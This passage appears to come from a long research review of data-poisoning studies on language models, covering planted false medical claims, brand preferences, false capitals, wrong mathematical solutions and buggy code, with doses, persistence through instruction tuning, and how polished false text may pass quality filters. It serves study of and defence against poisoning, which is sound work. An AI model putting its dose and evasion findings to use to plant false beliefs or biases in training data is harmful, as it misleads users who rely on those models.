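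Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at the lowest dose. The increase could be relative or in percentage points. If a clean model writes a harmful passage 10% of the time, a relative increase would bring that to 10.5%, and an increase in points would bring it to 14.8%. An increase in points is more plausible, because it would take tens of thousands of passages per model to tell 10.5% from 10% reliably, and the reviewers read hundreds.

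The 0.001% dose was a much larger share of what the corpus contained about vaccines. If there were 40,000 other documents on the subject, which is only a guess, the 2,000 false ones would make up 4.8% of the total, and frequency matching would predict a rise of up to about 5 points. Frequency matching alone may therefore explain the result.

### Normal scores on medical exams

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the benchmarks researchers usually use for medical models. Alber and colleagues tested them on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams and on questions about research abstracts. They also used LAMBADA and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a general test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.

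The poison therefore corrupted knowledge of the subject it targeted and left general ability about the same. The scores are poor evidence that the medical knowledge was intact, because an exam that covers all of medicine contains few questions on any one topic. Tian and Rizoiu, for example, continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, on documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body. The model then preferred the wrong location on all 12 of their test prompts. They also tested it on the MMLU exam, where only six of the 14,042 questions mention the spleen and only two ask where it is. The model got both right.

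The medical results are discouraging for someone who wants to lower a model's general quality. Hundreds of millions of false tokens did no damage that the benchmarks could detect, but the benchmarks are not very sensitive. Gibberish at a dose of 1% would raise the loss by about 0.1% at most, which exams with a few hundred or a few thousand questions would also miss. Models of 1.3 billion parameters also tend to do badly on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

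### Brand preferences and instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues planted opinions rather than false facts, but they varied dose and model size systematically. For each of three rivalries (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one side, planted 40 and kept the other 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it gives the favourable answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

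At a poison rate of 0.1%, the scores of all five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, rose by 19 to 21 points over clean models. At 0.001%, the rise was 3 points for the smallest model and 11 for the largest. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate a bigger model also trained on more planted text. The table gives estimates of the amount. The larger rise therefore doesn't by itself show that bigger models are easier to poison.

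| Parameters | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Models trained on similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts, even when their poison rates differed by a factor of ten, though the match is loose in the middle two rows. Overall, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found for triggers.

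The planted texts also repeated many times. At about 50 tokens each, 280,000 tokens would be roughly 140 copies of each of the 40 texts. Deduplication that cuts repeated passages, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, could remove many of those copies.

Graf and colleagues then instruction-tuned every model on unpoisoned chat and safety examples. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, the format most like ordinary prose, the largest model kept none of its shift.

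The three rivalries come from an earlier study, *Persistent pre-training poisoning of LLMs* (2024), whose results were less reassuring. Graf and colleagues cite it as evidence that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning and safety training. Tian and Rizoiu cite it for effects that survive both instruction tuning and preference optimization, a later stage that trains the model to produce answers people prefer. One possible reason for the difference is that chat training contains nothing resembling a trigger phrase, so it does little to change how the model responds to one. A mild preference between two car makers is also a much weaker association than the one between a trigger phrase and its response.

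It isn't safe to conclude that instruction tuning would also remove false facts. Graf and colleagues' tuning data apparently didn't correct the brand claims, so the preference seems to have faded as a side effect. Tian and Rizoiu, in contrast, poisoned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with false capitals and then trained it further on geography text that left out the affected countries. The model then named the false capital on 146 of 165 test prompts, up from 121 before the further training. However, that model was given far heavier doses of poison, and its further training used raw text rather than chat examples.

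### The counting rule in practice

Two studies of continued pretraining planted false facts in large enough amounts that their results can be compared with frequency matching. The doses were too high to show much about what a web campaign could achieve.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a corpus about only 52 facts. For each fact, they used GPT-5 to generate a plausible wrong answer, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal, and checked it by hand. They presented the claims in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. Each run covered about 12 million tokens, or 230,000 per fact, and the false share was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

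With 10% false text, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55% of the time. Roughly another third of the answers matched neither version. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 10% false text, 8% of its answers were false and 64% were correct. Among the answers that matched either version, 11% were false, close to the 10% that frequency matching predicts.

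Tian and Rizoiu took 11 countries at a time and trained models on 465 true statements of each capital, plus between 100 and 1,000 false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then measured how strongly the models preferred the false city to the true one, on a scale where 50% means no preference.

| False statements per country | False share of all statements | Preference, 0.5 billion parameters | Preference, 1.5 billion parameters |
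|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 17% | not tested |
| 500 | 52% | | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 61% | 57% |

The preferences follow the counts fairly closely. Part of the agreement may be luck, because the measure compares only two cities and averages over the tokens in their names. The models' most probable answers also matched the counting rule's predictions. With 500 false statements against 465 true ones, both models favoured the wrong capital in about 55% of cases, and with 1,000 false statements they always did.

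The models' original pretraining seems to have had little effect on the outcome. Presumably all of them had read many times that Paris is the capital of France, but the new training was recent, concentrated and repeated. In pretraining from scratch, false statements compete with everything else in the corpus, including text that indirectly supports the truth.

Two of Churina and colleagues' findings fit the counting rule less well. One is the switch from true to false answers, which they describe as a sudden jump after long plateaus. This could be an effect of their measure, which records only which answer is more probable. If a model's probability for the tiger climbs steadily from 45% to 55%, the recorded answer flips all at once.

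They also report that well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or date-specific ones. The counting rule predicts the reverse, since false text should most easily overwhelm obscure facts. But they used the same very large dose of false text for every fact, which would hide any protection well-known facts get from the rest of a normal corpus. With only 52 facts, the pattern may also depend on a few odd questions.

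### Related questions and decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a model that has learned a false capital uses it in a game that the training text never mentioned. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to choose a city and can correct for one wrong answer. The table compares models trained on 1,000 true or 1,000 false statements per country.

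| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in the game (true training, then false) | Game accuracy (true training, then false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |

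The models nearly always gave the false capital when asked directly but seldom acted on it. Some still got much worse at the game. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, though it chose the planted city only 10 points more often. A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can end up choosing a third city.

A model can answer the direct question correctly and still be affected by the planted text. After training with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the false training switched its choice from the true capital to the planted one.

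Whether the falsehood spreads to related answers can depend on how a question is phrased. One poisoned model correctly named the euro when asked only for the currency of France's capital. When prompted to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Only four prompts passed the researchers' checks for a clean example of this, so the result shows that such spread is possible but not how common it is.

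Churina and colleagues found that their models could also generate explanations supporting the planted answers. One model, trained on the false claim that helium has atomic number 4, produced the explanation that helium has four protons. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before this training, but they gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones.

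The most realistic material in these studies comes from Facebook. During Australia's bushfires of 2019 and 2020, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu planted 100 passages with the false claim in 256,000 tokens of training text, a poison rate of 1.76%. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, according to the paper's appendix. They asked it 12 questions about the fires in each of three runs. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

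Only 7 of those 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a check for the planted number would have missed more than half. In a follow-up experiment, training on passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described the people as arrested for arson still led to the false claim in 7 of 12 answers, while training on passages with the wrong number but the right legal wording never did. The models learned the story and the number separately, and whether they learned the false story depended on a few words of legal description.

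Training on true statements later doesn't always repair the damage. Tian and Rizoiu poisoned a model by replacing every true statement about the target capitals with a false one, then trained it on the true statements. It went back to preferring the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its game accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An unpoisoned model given the same correction scored 88.4%. When the poisoning added false statements but kept the true ones, the corrected model scored 82.7%. That case is closer to web poisoning, where the true pages stay in the corpus.

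### When the language broke down

In some of these runs, the models stopped producing sensible text. Churina and colleagues describe two stages. Early in training, a poisoned model fluently justifies its false answer. Later it still gives the answer but can no longer explain it. When asked about five times six, one model wrote "5 × 6 = 25" over and over. When asked to explain why it had named Marseille as the capital of France, another wrote a request for tips for a long weekend there.

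False facts probably did not cause the breakdown, because a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text was 90% true broke down in the same way, with an answer that trailed off into fragments of the word "estivation". The requests for travel tips sound like the social media style the team used for some of the training text. Training on millions of tokens about 52 facts, mostly rephrasings of the same few sentences, would harm a model even if every sentence were true.

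As a control, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on true capitals as well as false ones, using 128 statements per capital and a small set of background documents. They then gave the models 768 prompts that called for a choice between A and B. Llama 3.1 failed on all of them after training on true capitals, repeating a passage each time, and on 648 after training on false ones. Gemma 2 failed on 271 after training on true capitals and on none after training on false ones. Most of the failed answers contained text copied from the background documents, which suggests that the models had memorised a small, repetitive corpus.

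### Which source a model believes

Models may give some documents more weight than others, which frequency matching doesn't account for. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models learn from texts that contradict each other. It found that pretrained models learn faster from formal text and from text with fewer spelling mistakes, and tend to favor the claims in such text when sources conflict. The preference held across models and languages and was stronger in larger models.

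They trace the preference to agreement with the majority. If formal pages in the training data usually agree with most other pages, formality becomes a sign that a statement is reliable, and the model gives more weight to new statements written formally. They could also create new preferences and erase old ones by changing how consistently text with a given feature agreed with the majority. The source tags in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues seem to work in a similar way.

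The counting formula can include this as a weight $w$ on each planted document:

$$q \approx \frac{w\,n_{\text{false}}}{w\,n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

In the earlier example, 250 false pages against 10,000 true ones gave the wrong year a probability of 2.4%. If the false pages are polished and the model gives each of them three times the usual weight, the probability rises to 7%. The factor of three is invented. If the false pages are sloppy and each gets one third of the usual weight, the probability falls to 0.8%.

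This gives fluent false text another advantage, because the style that gets a page through a quality classifier may also make a model more likely to adopt its claims. The advantage shrinks in a well-filtered corpus, where the surviving true pages are polished too. It could disappear if polished falsehoods became common enough that polish no longer correlated with the majority view, since by Li and colleagues' account models would then stop favoring polished text.

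### General capability

Tian and Rizoiu come closest to measuring whether false facts make a model worse in general. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on two kinds of false statements, one giving Beijing as Spain's capital and the one about the spleen. They also trained it on a matching set of true statements for each. The table shows the models' MMLU scores.

| Training | Spain's capital | Spleen |
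|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| True statements | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| False statements | 73.0% | 69.3% |

The model scores 4 to 8 points lower after training on false facts (first and last rows), but more than 90% of that loss also occurs after training on true ones, because narrow further training makes a model forget other things. The remaining gap of 0.2 to 0.3 points is within the margin of error. In a version of the test with five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on false capitals scored 1.2 points below the one trained on true capitals, which is unlikely to be chance. But when the researchers repeated the capital training with other random seeds, one model trained on true capitals scored only 61.1%, more than 10 points below its counterpart trained on false ones. Differences between runs are therefore much larger than any effect of the falsehoods.

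Churina and colleagues claim a broader loss. Their poisoned models did much worse on HellaSwag, and they attribute this to the false data because a model trained on true statements declined only modestly. Their numbers don't support the distinction very well. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529 before training, and its score fell by an average of between 0.12 and 0.16 over the poisoned runs. The version trained on true statements fell by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints, though by less early on. The poisoned models also declined about as much with 10% false text as with 100%, or slightly more, which would be strange if falsehood caused the decline.

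The 7-billion-parameter models lost more on HellaSwag, between 0.21 and 0.27, but improved on a logic test from 0.47 to at least 0.73. The team trained no truthful control of that size, so neither change can be attributed to false facts.

None of these studies shows a broad loss of capability from false facts, but each planted errors on too few subjects to test for one well. Tian and Rizoiu corrupted a dozen capitals or fewer in each run, Churina and colleagues used 52 facts, and Alber and colleagues planted articles on ten concepts per area.

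A proper test would pretrain one model on text containing false statements about thousands of subjects, at a poison rate of perhaps 1% to 5%, and a second model on the same text with the facts corrected. The difference in held-out loss and benchmark scores would measure the harm per token *h* of fluent false text separately from the value of its good English. Nobody seems to have published such a pair of runs.

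## Training runs with wrong mathematics

A wrong way of solving equations could affect every problem that uses it, whereas a wrong date mostly affects its own subject. Mathematics is also convenient for experiments, because a program can write thousands of problems, solve and check them, and insert any kind of mistake the researcher wants. But nearly all the evidence on pretraining comes from one author's experiments with small models. The rest of the evidence is from fine-tuning, in which a model that already knows some mathematics trains briefly on flawed solutions.

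### One right solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov published the first results in March 2026 in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. The heavily revised version is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Both are preprints, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiments.

The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. A solution with a random error might expand the bracket correctly but end with 2x + 11. A coherent error might be to always multiply only the first term in a bracket, which here gives 6x + 5 and then 2x + 5.

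After training, Krestnikov gives the model a problem and calculates the probability $p_{\text{right}}$ of the correct solution and the probability $p_j$ of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. The measure is the correct solution's share of the total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}} + \sum_j p_j}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many different wrong solutions there are. A higher score indicates a preference for the truth.

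A second corpus contains each problem only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. This is closer to the web, where correct and incorrect pages rarely cover the same exercise. The table gives the correct solution's average share in both corpora.

| Parameters | Both solutions, random errors | One solution, random errors | One solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
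| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

With random errors, the largest model favours the correct solution on both corpora. Smaller models favour it only on the second corpus, and only from 12 million parameters up. The smallest models can score low without preferring errors. When Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, where a perfect score is 100%, the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. The 3.5-million one scored only 64.1%, because it was so uncertain about the algebra that it gave over a third of the probability to the many possible wrong answers.

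Even 59% is a mild preference, since the model gives correct solutions about 1.4 times the probability of randomly wrong ones (59% against 41%).

With one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to answer length. The false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and an imperfect model loses a little probability on each token it has to predict. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The exception was a separate series of runs, in which the share was 55.6% with the simplest false rule at 86 million parameters, and 51% to 53% with rules that needed 4 to 64 constants.

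If models have no preference between a true rule and a false one, they should favour whichever is more common in the training data. Models with 3.5 million parameters favoured the false solution on 72% of problems when the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, and on 90% when it supplied 80%.

The errors also affected what the models wrote. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while models trained with one false rule per problem type solved 35.5%. The gap was widest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. Neither kind of model solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. The counting argument predicts that false rules lower accuracy more than random errors do, because only an error repeated consistently is as common as the right answer.

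### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference

The first version of the paper used a simpler test, which counted how often the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model did so in 89.1% of cases, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

As the counting argument predicts, a model that gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones can still rate the correct solution above each wrong one, because the wrong solutions split their half.

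Krestnikov's runs with several false rules show this. For each type of problem, the generator had a pool of false rules and picked one at random each time it wrote a wrong solution. The models had 3.5 million parameters.

| False rules in the pool | Probability of each in a frequency-matching model | Pairs won by the correct solution | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46.6% | 47.9% |
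| 2 | 25% | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 88.3% | 38.7% |

As the number of rules grows, the correct solution beats the incorrect one in more pairs, but its share of the probability does not increase. The first version presented the rising number of wins as evidence that models favour truth more as falsehoods become more varied. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and the broader claim that the preference grows steadily as the errors get harder to compress.

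The revised paper estimates that pair tests overstate the preference three- to fourfold. On the main corpus, the 86-million-parameter model wins 87.4% of pairs, 37 points above chance, but its share is only 9 points above 50%. Other results from the first version came from the same test, including the finding that the correct solution wins about two thirds of pairs even when nine in ten training solutions are randomly wrong. Krestnikov still reports a similar figure but no longer treats it as evidence of a preference. The test is still valid when only one wrong solution is possible, as in the runs where the false rule supplied 60% or 80% of the solutions.

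Some caution about the remaining results seems reasonable, since a single author designed the experiments and then found a serious flaw in them. But the author also ran the checks that exposed it, published the code and the results of individual runs, and trained more than 500 models. The numbers are more trustworthy than those in the first version, though they come from small models trained almost entirely on algebra and arithmetic.

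### Random-looking errors with a pattern

Mistakes can follow a rule and still look random to someone who reads only a few of them. Krestnikov tested this by training models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on multiplications whose answers were off by one of ten fixed amounts. A digit calculated from the problem determined which amount. As an invented example, the answer might be 7 too high whenever that digit is 3 and 2 too high whenever it is 4.

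The correct solution's share was about 5 points above 50% with truly random errors and about 7 points below 50% with the patterned errors. The models barely learned the pattern when it depended on two digits and didn't learn it when it depended on three. In both cases the share went back to about 50%.

Despite the fall below 50%, the correct answer still had between 64% and 72% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern picked out. Krestnikov suggests that the fall happened because the models were less sure of the correct answer and spread some of its probability over other wrong ones. The random and patterned corpora also used different problems, so part of the 12-point gap could come from differences in how well the models had learned to multiply.

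Varying the errors in poisoned text doesn't by itself make them random. A program that produces false solutions by a fixed procedure may leave an unintended pattern that a model might learn.

### More errors than correct solutions

Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors per correct solution in the 86-million-parameter model. The last column of the table, calculated from the shares, shows how many wrong solutions had as much influence on the model as one correct solution.

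| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share | Measured, equal lengths only | Worth of one correct solution, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 1.8 |

The model favors correct solutions more than their frequency in the training data would predict, and this advantage doesn't shrink as random errors become more common. It may grow, but the evidence for that is thin, with two runs per row. Even with four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution is probably still the model's most likely single answer, because the wrong ones differ from each other.

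In the first version, Krestnikov tested whether evidence in the text itself could expose a false rule by adding observations to the training problems. If the rule gave 10 × 5 = 40, the text also included someone's count of 50 items. The models still showed no preference for the true rule, because the false rule was always wrong by a predictable amount and they could learn the correction as another regularity. Adding a later step from another area of mathematics that checked the earlier result worked better. With this check, the models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without it. These are pair tests only, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

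### Encyclopedia paragraphs

To test whether the results extend beyond mathematics, Krestnikov trained models of the same four sizes on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had names, places or dates replaced by others of the same type. In one corpus each name always had the same replacement, and in the other the replacement was random.

With consistent replacement, the models chose the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, slightly below chance. The pair test is valid here because each true paragraph had only one false version. The result agrees with the mathematical one.

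With random replacement, the true paragraph won about 70% of pairs, but this figure can't be interpreted, because there are so many possible wrong names that the true paragraph would win nearly 100% of pairs even with a model that only matched frequencies. Krestnikov tried to apply the share measure to paragraphs with a single replaced name, listing an average of 2,764 false versions of each. Models trained only on true paragraphs should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6% because the false versions, though each had a small probability, together outweighed the true one. The preference for truth over random errors therefore has solid support only in mathematics, where the list of possible mistakes is short.

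### Held-out loss

The first version of the paper also reports held-out loss on correct problems. A model of 3.5 million parameters trained only on correct solutions had a loss of 0.1313 per character. With half the solutions wrong, the loss was 0.1384 for random errors and 0.1374 for consistent ones, or 5.4% and 4.6% higher. The increase is about 0.1% for each percentage point of wrong text, near the top of the 0.04% to 0.11% range for gibberish. By this rough comparison, wrong mathematics does about as much harm per token as random tokens.

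The theory explains most of the rise in loss. An ideal model's extra loss per clean document is at most $-\log(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.69 when half the solutions are wrong. The bracket problem above and its solution take up about 125 characters, so the limit is 0.0055 per character. The measured rises were 0.0071 and 0.0061. With 90% of the solutions randomly wrong, the limit is 0.0184 per character and the measured rise was 0.0190. So the models seem to have learned correct algebra nearly as well as they would have without the wrong solutions, and mainly to have become less certain that a given solution would be correct.

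This calculation has several weak points. It takes the clean figure from a single run and the typical problem length from one example. Krestnikov regards these losses as a secondary check because they depend on how the test text is sampled. A percentage rise in loss on very predictable algebra is also not equivalent to the same percentage rise on web pages.

### Fine-tuning on flawed solutions

Evidence from larger models looks more reassuring at first. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on a mix of solutions with right and wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, then tested it on 500 other problems. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote all the solutions. Those with wrong answers were deliberately flawed and contained made-up formulas and false lemmas.

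| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% |
| Written by the large model, right final answer | 23% |
| Same, with 25% replaced by flawed solutions | 18% |
| Same, with 50% replaced | 14% |
| Same, with 75% replaced | 12% |
| All flawed | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate error rates, since training on data with 25% flawed solutions worked as well as training on human-written ones, and that accuracy falls by at most 9 points when every solution is flawed. Both comparisons are with human-written solutions, which differ from the model-written ones in style as well as correctness. Compared with training on correct solutions by the same large model, making 25% of the solutions flawed lowered accuracy by 5 points, and making all of them flawed lowered it by 15 points, or about two thirds. Before any fine-tuning,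 the small model solved 12% of the problems without worked examples in the prompt, so training only on flawed solutions probably left it worse than it was before.

The steady decline down the table is convincing, but differences of a point or two are too small to rely on. A score of around 20% on 500 problems has a standard error of almost 2 points, and each figure is the best score reached during its run.

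The team also tested solutions in which the large model had made an ordinary mistake. On a set of grade-school word problems, the small model scored 40% after training on these, 38% after training on solutions with right answers, and 29% after training on human-written ones. The labels "right" and "wrong" depend only on the final answer. When the team read ten solutions of each kind, six of the wrong ones had only minor problems, while four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. If a solution is mostly sound but its answer is wrong, most of the text is still useful for training, as is most of an accurate page with one false date.

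Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The same small model scored 36% after training on successful attempts and 16% after training on failed ones.

### Mistakes that carry forward

Earlier work suggests why some wrong solutions do so little harm. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 step-by-step calculations per task. They compared two ways of adding errors.

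To add 47 and 38, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, for a total of 85. A local error corrupts the written record without affecting the calculation, for example when the first step reads "write 9" but the answer is still 85. An error that carries forward changes the calculation itself. If the carried 1 is lost, the tens column comes to 7 and the answer to 75, and every step after the mistake is unreliable.

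The model learned addition perfectly even when local errors corrupted 70% of the digits in every example, and failed only at 90%. Errors that carried forward did much more damage. Rates above 50% ruined performance on every task, and when finding the median of a list, the model could no longer reliably halve a number at rates above 30%.

Havrilla and Iyer think that the model learns to use several earlier steps, so that one bad step doesn't mislead it. The frequency of the right digit may also explain part of the result. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one less than 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn from their frequencies which one is right.

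Plausible false solutions usually contain the damaging kind of error, which carries through to the answer, as the wrong sign does in the false solution to 3x − 6 = 12 shown earlier. Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing such text from both pretraining and fine-tuning data, though they tested only fine-tuning and left pretraining to future work. They also used random errors, so their experiments don't cover a false rule that every solution shares.

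### Why fine-tuning doesn't settle the question

Before fine-tuning, a model has already read a great deal of correct mathematics, which works against the influence of a few thousand flawed solutions. Gemma also predicted the flawed solutions more easily than the human-written ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.86, and a model learns less from text it already predicts well. A model pretrained from scratch has no such earlier knowledge, so the same share of wrong solutions could do more harm.

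Wrong mathematics could also do less damage in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning experiments concentrate the flawed text in one short stage and test the model immediately afterwards. In a web corpus, wrong solutions would be a tiny fraction of the mathematics, and pretraining would be followed by post-training, which for current models often includes a lot of checked mathematics. The damage from pretraining could therefore be larger or smaller than the fine-tuning results suggest.

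Mistakes can even help a model in pretraining if the text corrects them. In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on grade-school problems in which up to half the solution steps contained an error that the text immediately corrected. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%, although the models saw fewer problems in the same number of tokens. The researchers didn't need to exclude the wrong steps from the loss. A planted false solution contains no such corrections, so nothing in the text marks which steps are wrong.

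Attempts to get the same benefit after pretraining have had less success. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on calculations with inserted and then corrected errors. The models gained little or nothing in multiplication, and two of the three gained about 10 points in small Sudoku puzzles. One model detected 94% of the inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the kind that models make themselves. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to continue from a flawed first step. It then solved 24 of 100 problems with flawed openings, compared with 19 after the same training without flawed openings, a difference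 that could be due to chance. These studies provide little evidence about poisoning because neither trained a model to imitate mistakes. Wu and colleagues left the wrong steps out of the loss, and Amjith and colleagues rewarded only right answers.

None of these experiments tested whether general reasoning got worse. Krestnikov tested models on the same four kinds of problem they had trained on, and Havrilla and Iyer tested theirs on the same kinds of arithmetic. Chandra and colleagues ran the broadest test, using competition problems, but these were still in the same subject as the fine-tuning. To find out whether the damage spreads, researchers would need to pretrain a model on ordinary web text with wrong mathematical solutions mixed in, then test it on subjects such as physics or law in which every page was left correct.

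## Buggy code in training data

Researchers who study wrong mathematics usually have to produce it themselves, but they can collect wrong code from public repositories, which are full of bugs. Developers have trained models on these repositories for years. During training, they can run code to check what it does, which they can't do with most prose.

### Bugs that are already in the corpus

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir et al., 2026), a review of 126 studies, treats it as well known that GitHub and similar sources contain buggy code. *Model See, Model Do* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess et al., 2026) cites an audit of Stack v2, a public collection of code in 619 programming languages, which found that 17% of the files were outdated copies and that about 17% of the newer versions were bug fixes. By this estimate, roughly 3% of the files (17% of 17%) contained a bug that somebody had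 already fixed elsewhere, not counting bugs that nobody has noticed.

A campaign such as Poison Fountain would add to the buggy code already in training data. If planted files made up 0.1% of a code corpus, the share of files with a known bug would rise from about 2.9% to 3.0%. This comparison is crude because a planted file could contain many more bugs than an ordinary one, and the planted bugs might all follow one rule.

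A quality classifier that rewards tidy, well-organised text can easily miss a subtle bug. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java program that should read from two objects, p1 and p2, but whose second line reads from p1 again. Only one character is wrong, the program compiles, and the line looks like its neighbours.

A compiler rejects code with broken syntax, and a test can reveal that a function returns 7 when it should return 12. But most bugs in code that compiles only show up when somebody runs the right test, and doing that for a whole corpus costs money.

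### Which version the model trained on

Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied whether models repeat the bugs in their training data. They took 16,899 pairs of a buggy line and its fix from open-source Java projects, each bug small enough to fix by changing one statement. They checked which versions appeared in Stack v2, then tested models trained on it: StarCoder2 (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters), JetBrains' Mellum (4 billion) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion).

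To search 68 terabytes of code, the team used Data Portraits, a tool that stores compressed fingerprints of a corpus. It records consecutive 50-character stretches of each file, so any passage of at least 99 characters from the corpus must contain at least one whole recorded stretch. The team padded shorter lines with surrounding code to reach that length.

They then gave each model the code before the line and had it write five continuations. The models reproduced the buggy line much more often than the fix, whichever version had been in the training data. They did so most often when only the bug had been there. When only the fix had been there, StarCoder2 wrote the fix slightly more often and SmolLM3 hardly more often, if at all. The paper gives these rates only in charts, but its tables report a related measure, which is how often a model gives the fix a higher average probability per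 token than the bug. (The average is a geometric mean, so it ranks the two versions as the loss would.)

| Version in the training data | Share of pairs | Average commits before the fix | StarCoder2 7B prefers the fix | SmolLM3 prefers the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 4,735 | 57% | 56% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 6,373 | 62% | 54% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 14,152 | 44% | 44% |
| Both | 13% | 9,328 | 51% | 49% |

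The preference for the fix was 12 to 13 points lower when only the bug was in the training data than when neither version was. When only the fix was in the data, the preference was 5 points higher than that baseline for StarCoder2 and 2 points lower for SmolLM3. The table omits Mellum because its figures for the "neither" and "both" groups match StarCoder2's to the second decimal on six of seven measures, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

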